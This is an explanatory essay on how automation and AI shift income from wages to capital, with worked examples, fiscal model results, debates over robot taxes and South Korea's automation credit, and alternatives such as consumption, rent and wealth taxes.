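# Automation, the falling labor share and the taxes that fund governments

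## How wages fund governments, and what automation does to that revenue

Governments in rich countries pay for pensions, health care, schools and defense mostly by taxing their residents, most of whom live on wages. The income, spending or property that a government taxes is its tax base. When a firm replaces staff with machines or software, money it used to spend on wages goes to the owners of the equipment, so automation can shrink one tax base and enlarge another. Economists track this shift with the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest is the capital share, which includes profits, interest and rent.

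A shift from wages to capital income would change tax revenue in the United States because the two bear different effective tax rates, the share of income people actually pay in tax after deductions, deferral and exemptions. The top federal rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios's *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, and much capital is held in tax-protected retirement accounts and endowments. Wages also bear payroll taxes, which fund pensions and health insurance.

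Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024, according to RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). That figure overstates the dependence on wages, because the individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and the profits of unincorporated businesses. Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank* gives a lower estimate of about three quarters of federal tax revenue. Most European countries also tax labor more heavily than capital, as Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) note in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, and they depend more on that revenue because they fund health care and education through taxes rather than user fees.

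### The labor share today

Two official measures put the US labor share at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure covers nonfarm business, about 76 percent of GDP, and fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It includes the self-employed by assuming that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The Commerce Department's measure covers the whole economy and doesn't adjust for the self-employed. By that measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half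 of that income.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in the labor share, which began in 2001 according to Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, cited in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics series stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) reported in *A new low for American workers*. Economists still disagree about how much automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income each contributed to the decline.

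### The arithmetic

Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 30 percent of it in tax, which yields 18. Owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15 percent, which yields 6 and brings total revenue to 24.

Now automation moves 10 from workers to owners. The 50 left to labor yields 15 in tax, the 50 that goes to capital yields 7.5, and total revenue drops to 22.5 with output unchanged. At the new split, output would have to grow by about 6.7 percent to bring revenue back to 24 (24 divided by 22.5 is 1.067). Revenue would still be only 22.5 percent of output, down from 24 percent.

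More generally, revenue as a share of output equals the tax rate on capital plus the labor share times the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital. At the rates used here, that is 15 percent plus 0.15 times the labor share, so each percentage point that labor loses costs the government 0.15 percent of output every year until the share recovers or tax rates change. If AI pushes capital's share close to 100 percent, as the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood predict, revenue will fall close to 15 percent of output. Proposals to tax machines aim to close the gap between the two rates.

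Revenue can fall short of spending even if nobody's pay falls. If the same economy grows from 100 to 120 and all the growth goes to capital, workers still receive 60, which is now half the total. Revenue rises from 24 to 27, but a government that spends 24 percent of output would need 28.8, so it is 1.8 short. Whether this is a gain or a loss depends on how public spending changes as the economy grows, and the larger models differ on that.

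### Four models of public budgets

The most detailed American analysis is *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026). They start from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then add faster growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital) and vary who receives the extra income.

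| Who receives the extra income | Added productivity growth per year | Debt after 30 years, against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All households, in proportion to income | 0.5 points | 39% of GDP lower |
| Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 0.5 points | 49% of GDP lower |
| Richest fifth, through capital only | 1 point | 49% of GDP lower |
| Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 1 point | 94% of GDP lower |

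In the two cases with a full point of added growth, GDP ends up about 35 percent higher than forecast, while unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and labor force participation falls by 4. When the richest fifth receive the gains as a mix of wages and capital income, the Treasury collects 25.9 percent of them, the average federal rate for that group. When all the gains go to capital, it collects 15 percent, and the reduction in debt shrinks by 45 points, to 49 points of GDP. That would still leave debt near 126 percent of GDP, which is above the peak after the Second World War, as Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*.

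The 15 percent rate rests on some guesswork. For new investments that earn only a normal return, the minimum an investor needs to invest, the CBO estimates tax rates of around 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on structures. Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent overall. For income from existing assets and profits above the normal return, they combine the corporate tax with a reduced capital gains rate and get 28 percent. They assume that AI income divides evenly between the two groups, which gives 19 percent, and subtract 4 points for evasion, which leaves 15. If most of AI's profits came from monopoly positions instead, the rate would be close to the 25.9 percent average, and much of the gap between 49 and 94 would close.

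All the results in the table depend on assumptions about public spending. In the case where all households gain, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from extra revenue. Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages, so they shrink relative to GDP as the economy grows. Dynan and colleagues also follow the CBO in assuming that the spending Congress sets each year, on areas such as defense, transport and research, rises only with inflation for the first decade. By 2056 this spending is down to 4.5 percent of GDP, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025. But Congress has kept most of these categories roughly constant as a share of GDP for several decades, so Dynan and colleagues say the improvement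 may be "at least partly illusory."

They give no such breakdown for the case where only capital benefits. But they built that case by doubling an estimate derived from the 39-point case, and doubling the 30 points gives 60, more than the entire 49-point reduction. By this rough calculation, debt would not fall at all if Congress let spending keep pace with GDP.

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale looked at a shorter period and only at revenue. If AI brings GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year while the labor share falls, they project up to $216 billion of additional federal revenue in 2030, 3.3 percent above the CBO's baseline (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*). Axios compared that sum with a projected deficit of $2.2 trillion that year. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital shares stayed at their 2026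 levels, so the shift to capital offsets about half of the revenue that growth would otherwise add. If AI boosts growth slowly, 2030 revenue is almost unchanged. Because higher salaries face higher tax rates, revenue would also be higher if AI widens the spread of pay among wage earners and lower if AI narrows it.

Neither American study makes public services more expensive as the private economy automates. Bastani and colleagues do, for the 27 countries of the EU. Their starting point is an identity for the primary deficit, the deficit before interest payments, with everything expressed as a share of value added (roughly, GDP):

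deficit = E − *t*L × L − *t*K × (1 − L) − *t*C × (1 − E) − R

E is spending on public services, L is the labor share, the three *t*'s are the tax rates on labor, capital and private consumption, and R is all other taxes minus transfers and remaining spending. The terms for labor and capital work the same way as in the invented economy of 100. When L falls, the deficit widens in proportion to the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital, and if tax rates and R are fixed, only a fall in E can offset this.

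Automation raises output and, in the main version of the model, wages. Hospitals and schools employ a lot of people for what they produce, so the general rise in wages makes their services more expensive relative to other goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the benchmark scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each automated task costs 20 percent less at first. If governments then supply as much care and schooling as households want at the new prices, output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit still rises by nearly 1 percent of value added. Almost all of that increase comes from the loss of tax base, while the cost disease adds less than 0.1 percentage points. The deficit widens even when automation moves as fast in public services as in private firms.

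If governments freeze public services in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points instead of rising. Output grows by 14 percent, and services shrink by about 2 points as a share of value added. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, but households would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. When the deficit does rise, it rises more in countries with a large tax gap. In Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the increase is less than a third of what it is in Slovakia and Greece.

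In one variation that Bastani and colleagues ran, foreign investors supply all the additional capital, and the deficit widens even with services frozen because the income leaves the country before anyone spends it there. In another, governments tie pensions and other cash benefits to prices or wages, instead of letting them grow in line with GDP as in the benchmark, and the saving exceeds the whole increase in the deficit. As in the United States, the budget improves when someone's benefits or services fall behind the rest of the economy.

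Price and Suresh let AI take over much more work than the other three teams do. They simulate a world in which AI replaces all human labor and a transitional one in which it replaces 10 percent of the workforce. They also vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. Under monopoly, most of the lost wages turn into profit, which the government can at least tax, but corporate rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. Selling at cost is worse for the Treasury. Competitors with cheap AI undercut existing firms, margins disappear and prices drop. GDP in dollars, and the revenue that depends on it, can then shrink even though the real quantity of goods stays the same, while government debt, which is fixed in dollars, does not shrink with them. A good part of what labor loses reaches consumers as lower prices,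 which neither an income tax nor a profit tax touches, whereas in the invented economy all of it becomes capital income.

Price and Suresh estimate that automation would cause a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers found new jobs at similar pay. Highly paid office jobs matter most in their results because income in the United States is concentrated in those jobs.

### Would revenue actually fall?

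The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, considers the worry overblown. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, it calculates how far the labor share would have to drop for US government revenue to fall from one year to the next. With a labor share of 57 percent, revenue is about $4.7 trillion, and a year of ordinary growth raises it to $4.9 trillion. The share would have to fall to roughly 52 percent within the year to cancel that increase. To hold revenue below its starting level, the share would have to keep falling, to about 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth. Over the past 73 years, the labor share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year.

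ITIF's calculation subtracts the tax on the lost wages but adds nothing for the tax on the capital income that replaces them, which overstates the loss. But it also uses a labor tax rate of only 17 percent, which appears to leave out payroll taxes and so understates the loss. Dynan and colleagues estimate that payroll taxes make up roughly 15 percent of the cost of employing someone. Using the 15-point gap from the invented economy instead again gives a result close to five points in a year.

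Nothing in the recent data comes near that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) recorded a labor share of 53.8 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025 and a share one point lower two quarters later. In its series, the share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000, which is several times ITIF's long-run average but still slow compared with economic growth. ITIF is very probably right that a falling labor share alone will not make federal revenue shrink in dollars.

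Dollar totals overstate the recovery, though, because they include inflation. Growth from $4.7 to $4.9 trillion is more than 4 percent in a year, but part of that is higher prices, which the government also pays. Relative to GDP, the loss persists. At ITIF's 17 percent rate, a labor share five points lower reduces revenue by 0.85 percent of GDP in every later year, even after revenue has passed its old dollar level. By the tenth year of ITIF's scenario, revenue has only just returned to its starting level in dollars and has fallen by about a third as a share of GDP.

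ITIF also argues that people who lost work to earlier technologies moved into new occupations, and it expects the same again. That may well happen, and it would spare governments the cost of supporting displaced workers, but it would not by itself protect the tax base. In the model of Bastani and colleagues, every worker keeps a job and wages rise, but the deficit still widens because capital income grows faster than pay.

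If many people do not find new work, governments also face greater spending needs. A separate analysis by the Yale team, reported in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), projected that federal debt in 2035 would be 118 percent of GDP without an AI boom and 100.3 percent with a boom and full employment. If workers instead leave the labor force and each receive about $5,500 a year, in line with current unemployment benefits, debt would reach 108 percent. At $42,000 a year, the average value of retirement benefits, it would reach 112 percent, eliminating about two thirds of the boom's fiscal gain.

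## The robot tax: making firms pay when machines replace workers

A robot tax is any tax rule that makes a firm pay more when it replaces workers with machines. It can be a levy on each machine, a charge on firms that lay people off to automate, or a smaller tax deduction for equipment. The idea reached mainstream politics in 2017, as Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) recount in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* In February the European Parliament rejected a proposal to tax robot owners and spend the money on displaced workers, citing concerns about innovation. The next day Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates said governments should tax companies' use of robots. Former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called Gates's argument "profoundly misguided." In August South Korea announced that it would cut a tax break for automation equipment, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax.

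Gates wanted the tax to fund other types of employment, and he was willing to "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat," according to ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots*. No tax can fully achieve both aims. If a firm keeps its staff to avoid the tax, the government still collects tax on their wages but gets nothing from the robot tax, and the economy loses whatever the machine would have added. If the firm automates anyway, the government collects the robot tax, but the workers lose their jobs.

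Summers asked why Gates had singled out robots for a tax, when boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking had replaced workers too. He preferred to let the economy grow and then share out the gains.

### How tax rules favor machines

Abbott and Bogenschneider argue that firms sometimes automate to save tax, even when a person would do the job more cheaply. The owner of a machine pays no payroll tax on it, whereas US employers and employees each pay 6.2 percent of wages for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare. The owner can also deduct much of the machine's cost from taxable profit in the first few years, which is called accelerated depreciation. In their example, a firm that buys a $100,000 robot with a seven-year life deducts $50,000 in the first year and $30,000 in the second. If it pays a worker the same total over seven years, it deducts about $14,300 a year. Sales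 and value-added taxes also favor machines indirectly, because workers pay them when they spend their wages and so need higher pay, while most business machinery is exempt.

An example under current US tax rules shows roughly what these advantages are worth. Suppose a firm needs a job done for five years. A worker would do it for $50,000 a year, paid at the start of each year. At 5 percent interest, the firm would have to set aside about $227,300 today to cover the five salaries. Assume a machine that does the same job costs the same amount. The corporate tax rate is 21 percent, and since July 2025 the law has permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year.

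| In today's dollars | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | 227,300 | 227,300 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65%) | +17,400 | 0 |
| Corporate tax saved through deductions | −51,400 | −47,700 |
| Cost after tax | 193,300 | 179,600 |

The machine costs the firm $13,700 less than the worker, entirely because of the payroll tax. The firm would still buy the machine at $244,000, even though a worker could do the job for $16,700 less before tax. The immediate deduction gives the machine no advantage over the worker here, because the firm also pays for the machine earlier. But if the firm had to spread the deduction evenly over the five years, the machine's advantage would shrink to about $9,400.

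Daniel Hemel, a law professor, made a similar point against Abbott and Bogenschneider, arguing that a firm that hires the worker can put the money it hasn't yet spent into another deductible investment and draw on that to pay wages. Bogenschneider (2020) replied in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?* that this works only if the firm buys more business equipment. If it keeps the money in bonds, it gets no deduction and pays tax on the interest, which in the example above would add about $3,750 to the machine's advantage.

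The example also holds the worker's salary fixed. ITIF points to research showing that employers pass their share of payroll tax on to workers through lower wages. If they pass on all of it, abolishing the tax would raise salaries by the same amount and leave the choice between worker and machine unchanged. So the payroll tax creates a bias toward machines only to the extent that lower wages don't offset it.

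### Lost revenue and five remedies

Abbott and Bogenschneider base their estimate of the revenue at stake on a McKinsey finding that existing technology could automate work worth $2.7 trillion a year in US wages. Workers pay between 25 and 55 percent of their income in taxes of all kinds, which implies a loss of between $675 billion and about $1.5 trillion a year. Abbott and Bogenschneider call the method very rough, and the result is best read as a ceiling because it assumes that firms automate everything they can, displaced workers find no other jobs, and governments collect nothing from the income that replaces wages. Hemel adds that much of a robot's price goes to the engineers who designed it, who pay tax on their salaries. Bogenschneider answers that the engineers may work abroad, and that manufacturers can shift profits from software and patents to tax havens.

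Abbott and Bogenschneider propose five remedies, which governments could combine. The last column of the table gives Bogenschneider's later ratings, which he calls preliminary, of how much revenue each would raise.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main drawback | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallow deductions | Firms lose depreciation above a set level of automation | Does not restore the payroll taxes that fund social insurance | Moderate |
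| Automation tax | Firms pay more after layoffs that the Treasury attributes to automation, as they now do for unemployment insurance | Firms may rush layoffs before the law takes effect | Moderate |
| Tax preferences for human workers | Government drops the employer's payroll tax or lets firms deduct future wages early | Social Security runs out of money sooner | Negative |
| Corporate self-employment tax | Firms with high profits relative to their wage bill pay a substitute for payroll tax | Needs a normal ratio for each industry | High |
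| Higher corporate tax rate | All companies pay more on their profits | Also hits firms that do not automate | Moderate |

A higher corporate tax rate also makes every deduction worth more, including accelerated depreciation on robots, so Abbott and Bogenschneider recommend it only alongside the other measures. They base the corporate self-employment tax on profits because an earlier proposal by the writer William Meisel, which used sales per employee, would have heavily taxed discount retailers with large sales and thin margins.

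*How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, concedes that equal tax treatment of workers and machines would not by itself replace the lost revenue. It would let firms choose whichever is cheaper apart from taxes. When that is the machine, the government still loses the taxes on the worker's wages.

### Removing a subsidy

Economists have since tried to measure how much automation the tax system causes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, calculated that moving from the US tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. They estimated an effective tax rate on labor of about 25 percent over the past 40 years, according to Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*. Their estimated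 rate on equipment, software and structures fell from 15 percent in the 1990s to about 5 percent. The employment gain would be substantial, but the labor share gain is small next to the 11 points the US labor share has lost since 2000 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure.

They reason that machines a firm finds barely worth buying displace workers but add little output, so the economy loses little without them. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses the example of self-checkout machines to object that this argument leaves out any productive work the displaced cashiers go on to do. How much this omission matters depends on how quickly the cashiers find such work.

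If Congress can't adopt the best mix, smaller reforms could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent, and Acemoglu and colleagues would then add a separate tax on automation. Acemoglu prefers to remove the distortion. He told Brookings that ending "artificial incentives" such as bonus depreciation, which lets US firms deduct equipment early, would leave decisions about automation to private firms. The American results may not apply to Europe, where *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that tax changes had driven excessive automation.

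South Korea's reform is the closest thing to a real test of a robot tax. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reports that, before the reform, firms could subtract between 3 and 7 percent of their spending on automation equipment from their corporate tax. In 2018 the government cut this credit by 2 percentage points for medium-sized and large firms and kept it for small ones, according to *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026). The name "robot tax" is misleading because the reform only reduced a subsidy.

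Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, using industry data on robot installations and the accounts of individual firms. After the reform, Korean industries cut robot installations by 28 percent relative to the trend in their Japanese counterparts, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). Firms with easy access to money bought fewer robots, hired more people and invested more productively, which suggests that the credit had led them to buy too many robots. Firms short of money simply invested less.

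The effect on jobs is less certain. Holtmann and colleagues report that affected firms increased employment, while ITIF describes the average effect as statistically insignificant. A 28 percent drop relative to Japan is a surprisingly strong response to a 2-point change in price. ITIF gives a larger cut, from 7 to 3 percent for large firms, but that would still be modest. The 28 percent drop would also include the effect of any other trouble that hit Korean industry but not Japan's after 2018.

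Koreans still disagree about robot taxes. A 2025 article in The Korea Times opposed taxes on robots and AI use and urged the government to raise the investment credit to 10 percent for firms of all sizes.

### Penalizing automation

A robot tax that goes beyond removing subsidies, and makes machines more expensive than they would be under equal treatment, conflicts with a well-known result in economics. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government should avoid taxes that distort how firms produce, even if it has to raise money through taxes that distort what people buy and how much they work. On this view, a tax on equipment that firms buy from each other leads them to produce less than they could from the same resources. Without the tax, the economy could make more of every good, and the government could share out the extra through taxes on income and spending.

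The proof assumes that the government can set a different tax rate for every good and every kind of labor, and that it can tax away pure profits. In practice, income taxes depend on how much people earn rather than what work they do, so a government can't easily cut taxes just for the workers whose tasks machines are taking over. A robot tax can help these workers indirectly by keeping up demand for their work, which supports their pay.

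Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles built a model around this exception in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), in which robots can replace routine workers but make nonroutine workers more productive. Young people choose which kind of work to train for, but older routine workers can no longer switch. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until those older workers retire. In a 2018 version, which Bogenschneider quotes, the tax makes sense only while automation is partial. Once robots do all the routine work, there are no routine wages left to protect, and the tax only makes production less efficient.

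Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, found that the best policy could even be a subsidy. Routine workers tend to be in the middle of the pay scale, so a robot tax narrows the gap between them and the best paid but widens the gap between them and low-paid manual workers. With US data, the best policy is a tax, but its benefit is small and becomes negligible as robots get cheaper. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, put the best rate at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value.

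These models justify a robot tax as a way to reduce inequality, which gives little support to Gates's hope of replacing lost revenue. The machines in them take over routine work. If AI mainly displaces well-paid office workers instead, as Price and Suresh expect, the same reasoning could become an argument against taxing AI, since the tax would protect some of the highest salaries.

Falk and Tsoukalas make a different case, which Faivre and Cen (2026) summarize in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and most of that spending would have gone to companies other than their former employer. Each firm therefore keeps the full saving from a layoff but bears only a small part of the lost sales, so firms together automate more than is good for them. A tax on automation would make each firm take the wider loss into account. ITIF argues that the savings "are not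 buried" but reach consumers as lower prices, workers as higher wages or shareholders as profits, and that the recipients spend or invest them. The disagreement is over whether this new spending arrives quickly enough to replace what the laid-off workers no longer buy. It may not if most of the gain goes to wealthy shareholders, who tend to save more of any extra income.

### Growth, capital flight and the definition of a robot

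Opponents worry most about productivity. ITIF cites research by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, roughly what steam power added in Britain between 1850 and 1910. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, adds that firms can't capture all the benefits of new equipment, because workers take what they learn to their next employer. He concludes that governments should subsidize investment in equipment.

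Bogenschneider replies that removing tax advantages can raise productivity, because it stops firms from buying machines where a person would be more efficient. The Korean results support this claim, at least for firms with enough money to invest. An average across all robots is weak evidence about the ones that firms buy only for the tax break. Atkinson's argument about shared know-how is a good reason to subsidize new kinds of equipment, but a much weaker one for subsidizing machines that are already common.

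Firms could also move their robots abroad. Abbott and Bogenschneider accept that multinationals might do so if only one country disallowed deductions. In his later article, Bogenschneider argues that investment mostly flows to countries with high taxes, because a deduction is worth more where the tax rate is higher. A company that already makes profits in South Korea can reduce its tax bill by deducting the cost of a new factory there, but the same deduction would be worth nothing in a country with no corporate tax. The company can then shift the factory's profits elsewhere by adjusting the prices its subsidiaries charge each other.

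This helps explain why few manufacturers move to Caribbean tax havens, although skilled workers, suppliers and customers probably explain more of it. But it is a weak defense of robot taxes, because disallowing deductions for robots removes the attraction Bogenschneider describes. He also rates the investment incentives under that remedy as poor. His argument better supports a higher corporate tax rate that leaves deductions in place.

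A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot, and critics ask whether it would cover dishwashers and spreadsheets. Bogenschneider answers that owners already have to classify their machines for tax purposes. A dishwasher in a restaurant is taxed differently from one in a home, and auditors check the claims. But those rules depend on where and how a machine is used, while a robot tax would often depend on whether a person would otherwise have done the work, which is much harder to audit. AI makes the tax even harder to apply. Faivre and Cen point out that many companies adapt models that others have trained, so it is unclear who counts as the developer. They add that firms could relabel their software or redesign it slightly to fall outside any technical definition.

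Some designs avoid most of the problem of identifying robots. South Korea only had to lower the rate of an existing credit, and another option is a tax based on the ratio of profits to wages. A narrow definition that covers only industrial robots would be easy to enforce but would leave little to tax. In a debate with Abbott that Somers reported in *The case for taxing robots*, the economics columnist Ryan Avent argued that most robots are in manufacturing, especially car plants, while most people work in services. Avent opposed a robot tax and won over most of the audience, but he agreed with Abbott that governments should shift some of the tax burden from labor to capital.

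## Taxing consumption, profits and computing power instead of wages

Governments that want to depend less on taxing wages can tax what people buy, the profits companies make, or the hardware and software behind AI. Which works best depends partly on who gains when workers lose. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes two ways a new technology can leave workers behind. First, patents and weak competition let innovators earn more than their inventions cost to develop, so inequality rises even if nobody's pay falls. Second, the technology changes wages and the prices of other inputs to production. A translation program, for example, lowers translators' pay and raises the income of people who own what the program needs, such as the land under a data center.

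Many of these gains are windfalls, which a government can tax without changing what people do. Korinek and Stiglitz write that if Bill Gates had been told early on that the government would take half of everything he earned above $10 billion, it would hardly have affected his investments. In one of their models, firms can build any number of machines that replace workers, so in the long run only a resource in fixed supply, such as land, limits growth, and its owners collect all the gains. Taxing those gains does not reduce the supply of land, so the government can compensate workers in full and still leave the owners richer than before.

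The result fails if redistribution costs too much. Suppose a technology raises owners' income by 30 and cuts workers' income by 10. If transfers cost nothing, the government can compensate workers by taking 10 from the owners, who are still 20 ahead. If half of every dollar it takes is lost to administration, avoidance and reduced output, it has to take 20, and the owners are 10 ahead. If three quarters is lost, it would have to take 40, more than the owners gained. Workers then have good reason to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz think that everyone could probably gain from AI, because governments can also change patent terms and other rules that decide who gets what, but they don't rule out that redistribution could cost too much.

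### The ceiling on labor taxes

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labor. If *a* is the capital share and *e* is the elasticity of labor supply (roughly, the percentage by which people cut their hours when take-home pay falls by 1 percent), the maximum as a share of output is

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

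A higher tax rate *t* takes more of each dollar of wages but leads people to work less. Each remaining hour becomes more valuable, so total wages shrink less than hours do. Revenue is proportional to *t* × (1 − *t*)^(*e*(1 − *a*)). It is largest when *t* equals 1 / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)), and multiplying that rate by the labor share gives the ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling falls as follows.

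| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

US taxes total about 25 percent of GDP. At this elasticity, labor taxes alone could not raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29 percent, and just above that point the government would have to take 87 percent of wages. The formula assumes a fixed stock of machines, so the ceiling on revenue is lower if firms invest less when people work less. The ceiling limits revenue as a share of output, not in dollars.

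### Consumption taxes

As long as people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood want governments to rely mostly on consumption taxes. A constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people already own. Owners of capital therefore pay it too when they spend. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, whether the buyer earned the money or inherited it.

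The tax also does not reduce the reward for saving. At 5 percent interest, someone who waits a year to spend can still buy 5 percent more. A 25 percent tax on interest would reduce that to 3.75 percent, and after 30 years the saver would have about 30 percent less than without the tax. People would save less, and the economy would end up with fewer machines. In the model, the government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax that leaves nobody worse off. The proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely, responds to interest rates in the same way and has steady earning power throughout life, none of which is quite true.

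Consumption is about two thirds of the US economy, so a single consumption tax that replaced all current taxes would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) doubts that such a shift would be much of a shock. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), and the US income tax exempts many kinds of saving, which makes it resemble a consumption tax for most households.

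High rates would make the other weaknesses of a consumption tax more important. The tax makes a dishwasher more expensive compared with washing up by hand, and it gives sellers a reason to hide sales. The damage from these distortions grows with roughly the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the damage. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments may eventually need different rates for different goods, which most economists now consider not worth the trouble.

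A more basic objection is that people who lose their jobs spend less. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which favors taxing the use of AI, acknowledges that high unemployment would shrink consumption as well as wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that people spend 85 percent of labor income but only 35 percent of capital income. In the invented economy of 100, where workers receive 60 and owners 40, total spending at those rates is 65, and a consumption tax of about 37 percent raises 24. If automation moves 10 from workers to owners, spending drops to 60 and revenue to about 22.2, slightly less than the 22.5 raised by the taxes on wages and capital in the original example.

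In Korinek and Lockwood's framework, much of this loss is temporary. The owners' savings earn a return, and the government collects its share when they or their heirs spend the money. But a government that must pay unemployment benefits this year cannot wait a generation, and some fortunes are so large that nobody may ever spend them.

Consumption taxes also do little about concentrated wealth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call them generally regressive because they take a larger share of income from the poor. If the government pays out the revenue equally to everyone, a consumption tax still reduces income inequality, but by less than a capital tax with the same payout. Korinek and Lockwood accept part of this argument. They would add a tax on the normal return to capital, despite some lost investment, if evasion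 or politics kept consumption taxes too low.

Wossnig's simulation supports taxing wealth directly. Without taxes, its Gini coefficient for wealth settles at 0.63, on a scale from 0 (full equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). An income tax that funds a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while an annual wealth tax of 2 percent lowers it to about 0.15. The wealth tax result is far too optimistic for a real tax, because the simulated government can take company shares at their book value, with no fall in prices and little trouble enforcing the tax. Wossnig treats the size of the effect as an upper bound.

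### Profits above the normal return

Economic rent is income above the normal return, for example from a monopoly or a well-placed piece of land. By definition, investors would have gone ahead without it, so a government can tax it heavily without losing investment. One method is a cash-flow tax, which lets a firm deduct the full amount of an investment immediately, but not interest. Suppose the rate is 30 percent and a firm invests 100. The deduction saves the firm 30 in tax, so the government in effect pays for 30 percent of the project. If the project's returns have a present value of 100, the government gets its 30 back and collects no net tax. If they have a present value of 150, the government receives 45, a net gain of 15, which is 30 percent of the 50 in rent.

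The method works only if the government also pays its share of losses. It also makes it hard to distinguish rent from luck. An AI company that earns huge profits may have a monopoly, or it may be the one survivor among many risky ventures that investors might not have backed without the chance of such profits.

In *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2020) recommends looking for those who gain from new technology, such as landowners in Silicon Valley and New York. Land is easy to find and cannot move abroad. But all natural resources together earn less than 5 percent of income, a share that has been roughly flat, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. Even a 100 percent tax on that income would raise less than a fifth of current US revenue. Taxes on economic rents could replace much of the revenue from wages only if AI companies earned very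 large monopoly profits and governments could identify them. Korinek and Lockwood also list radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets as things to tax, and expect all of them to matter more as the capital share grows.

### If AI systems own the capital

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems, or a few owners who already consume all they want, hold nearly all the capital and reinvest most of what it earns. The government could then raise little from wages or human consumption and would have to tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever people take now can no longer grow.

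In the simplest case, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. Faster growth makes capital more valuable to leave in place, but it also makes future people richer, which is a reason to tax more now. These two effects cancel out, so the best rate stays the same. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the second effect is stronger, and the best rate is about 11 percent for AI capital that would grow by 20 percent a year untaxed.

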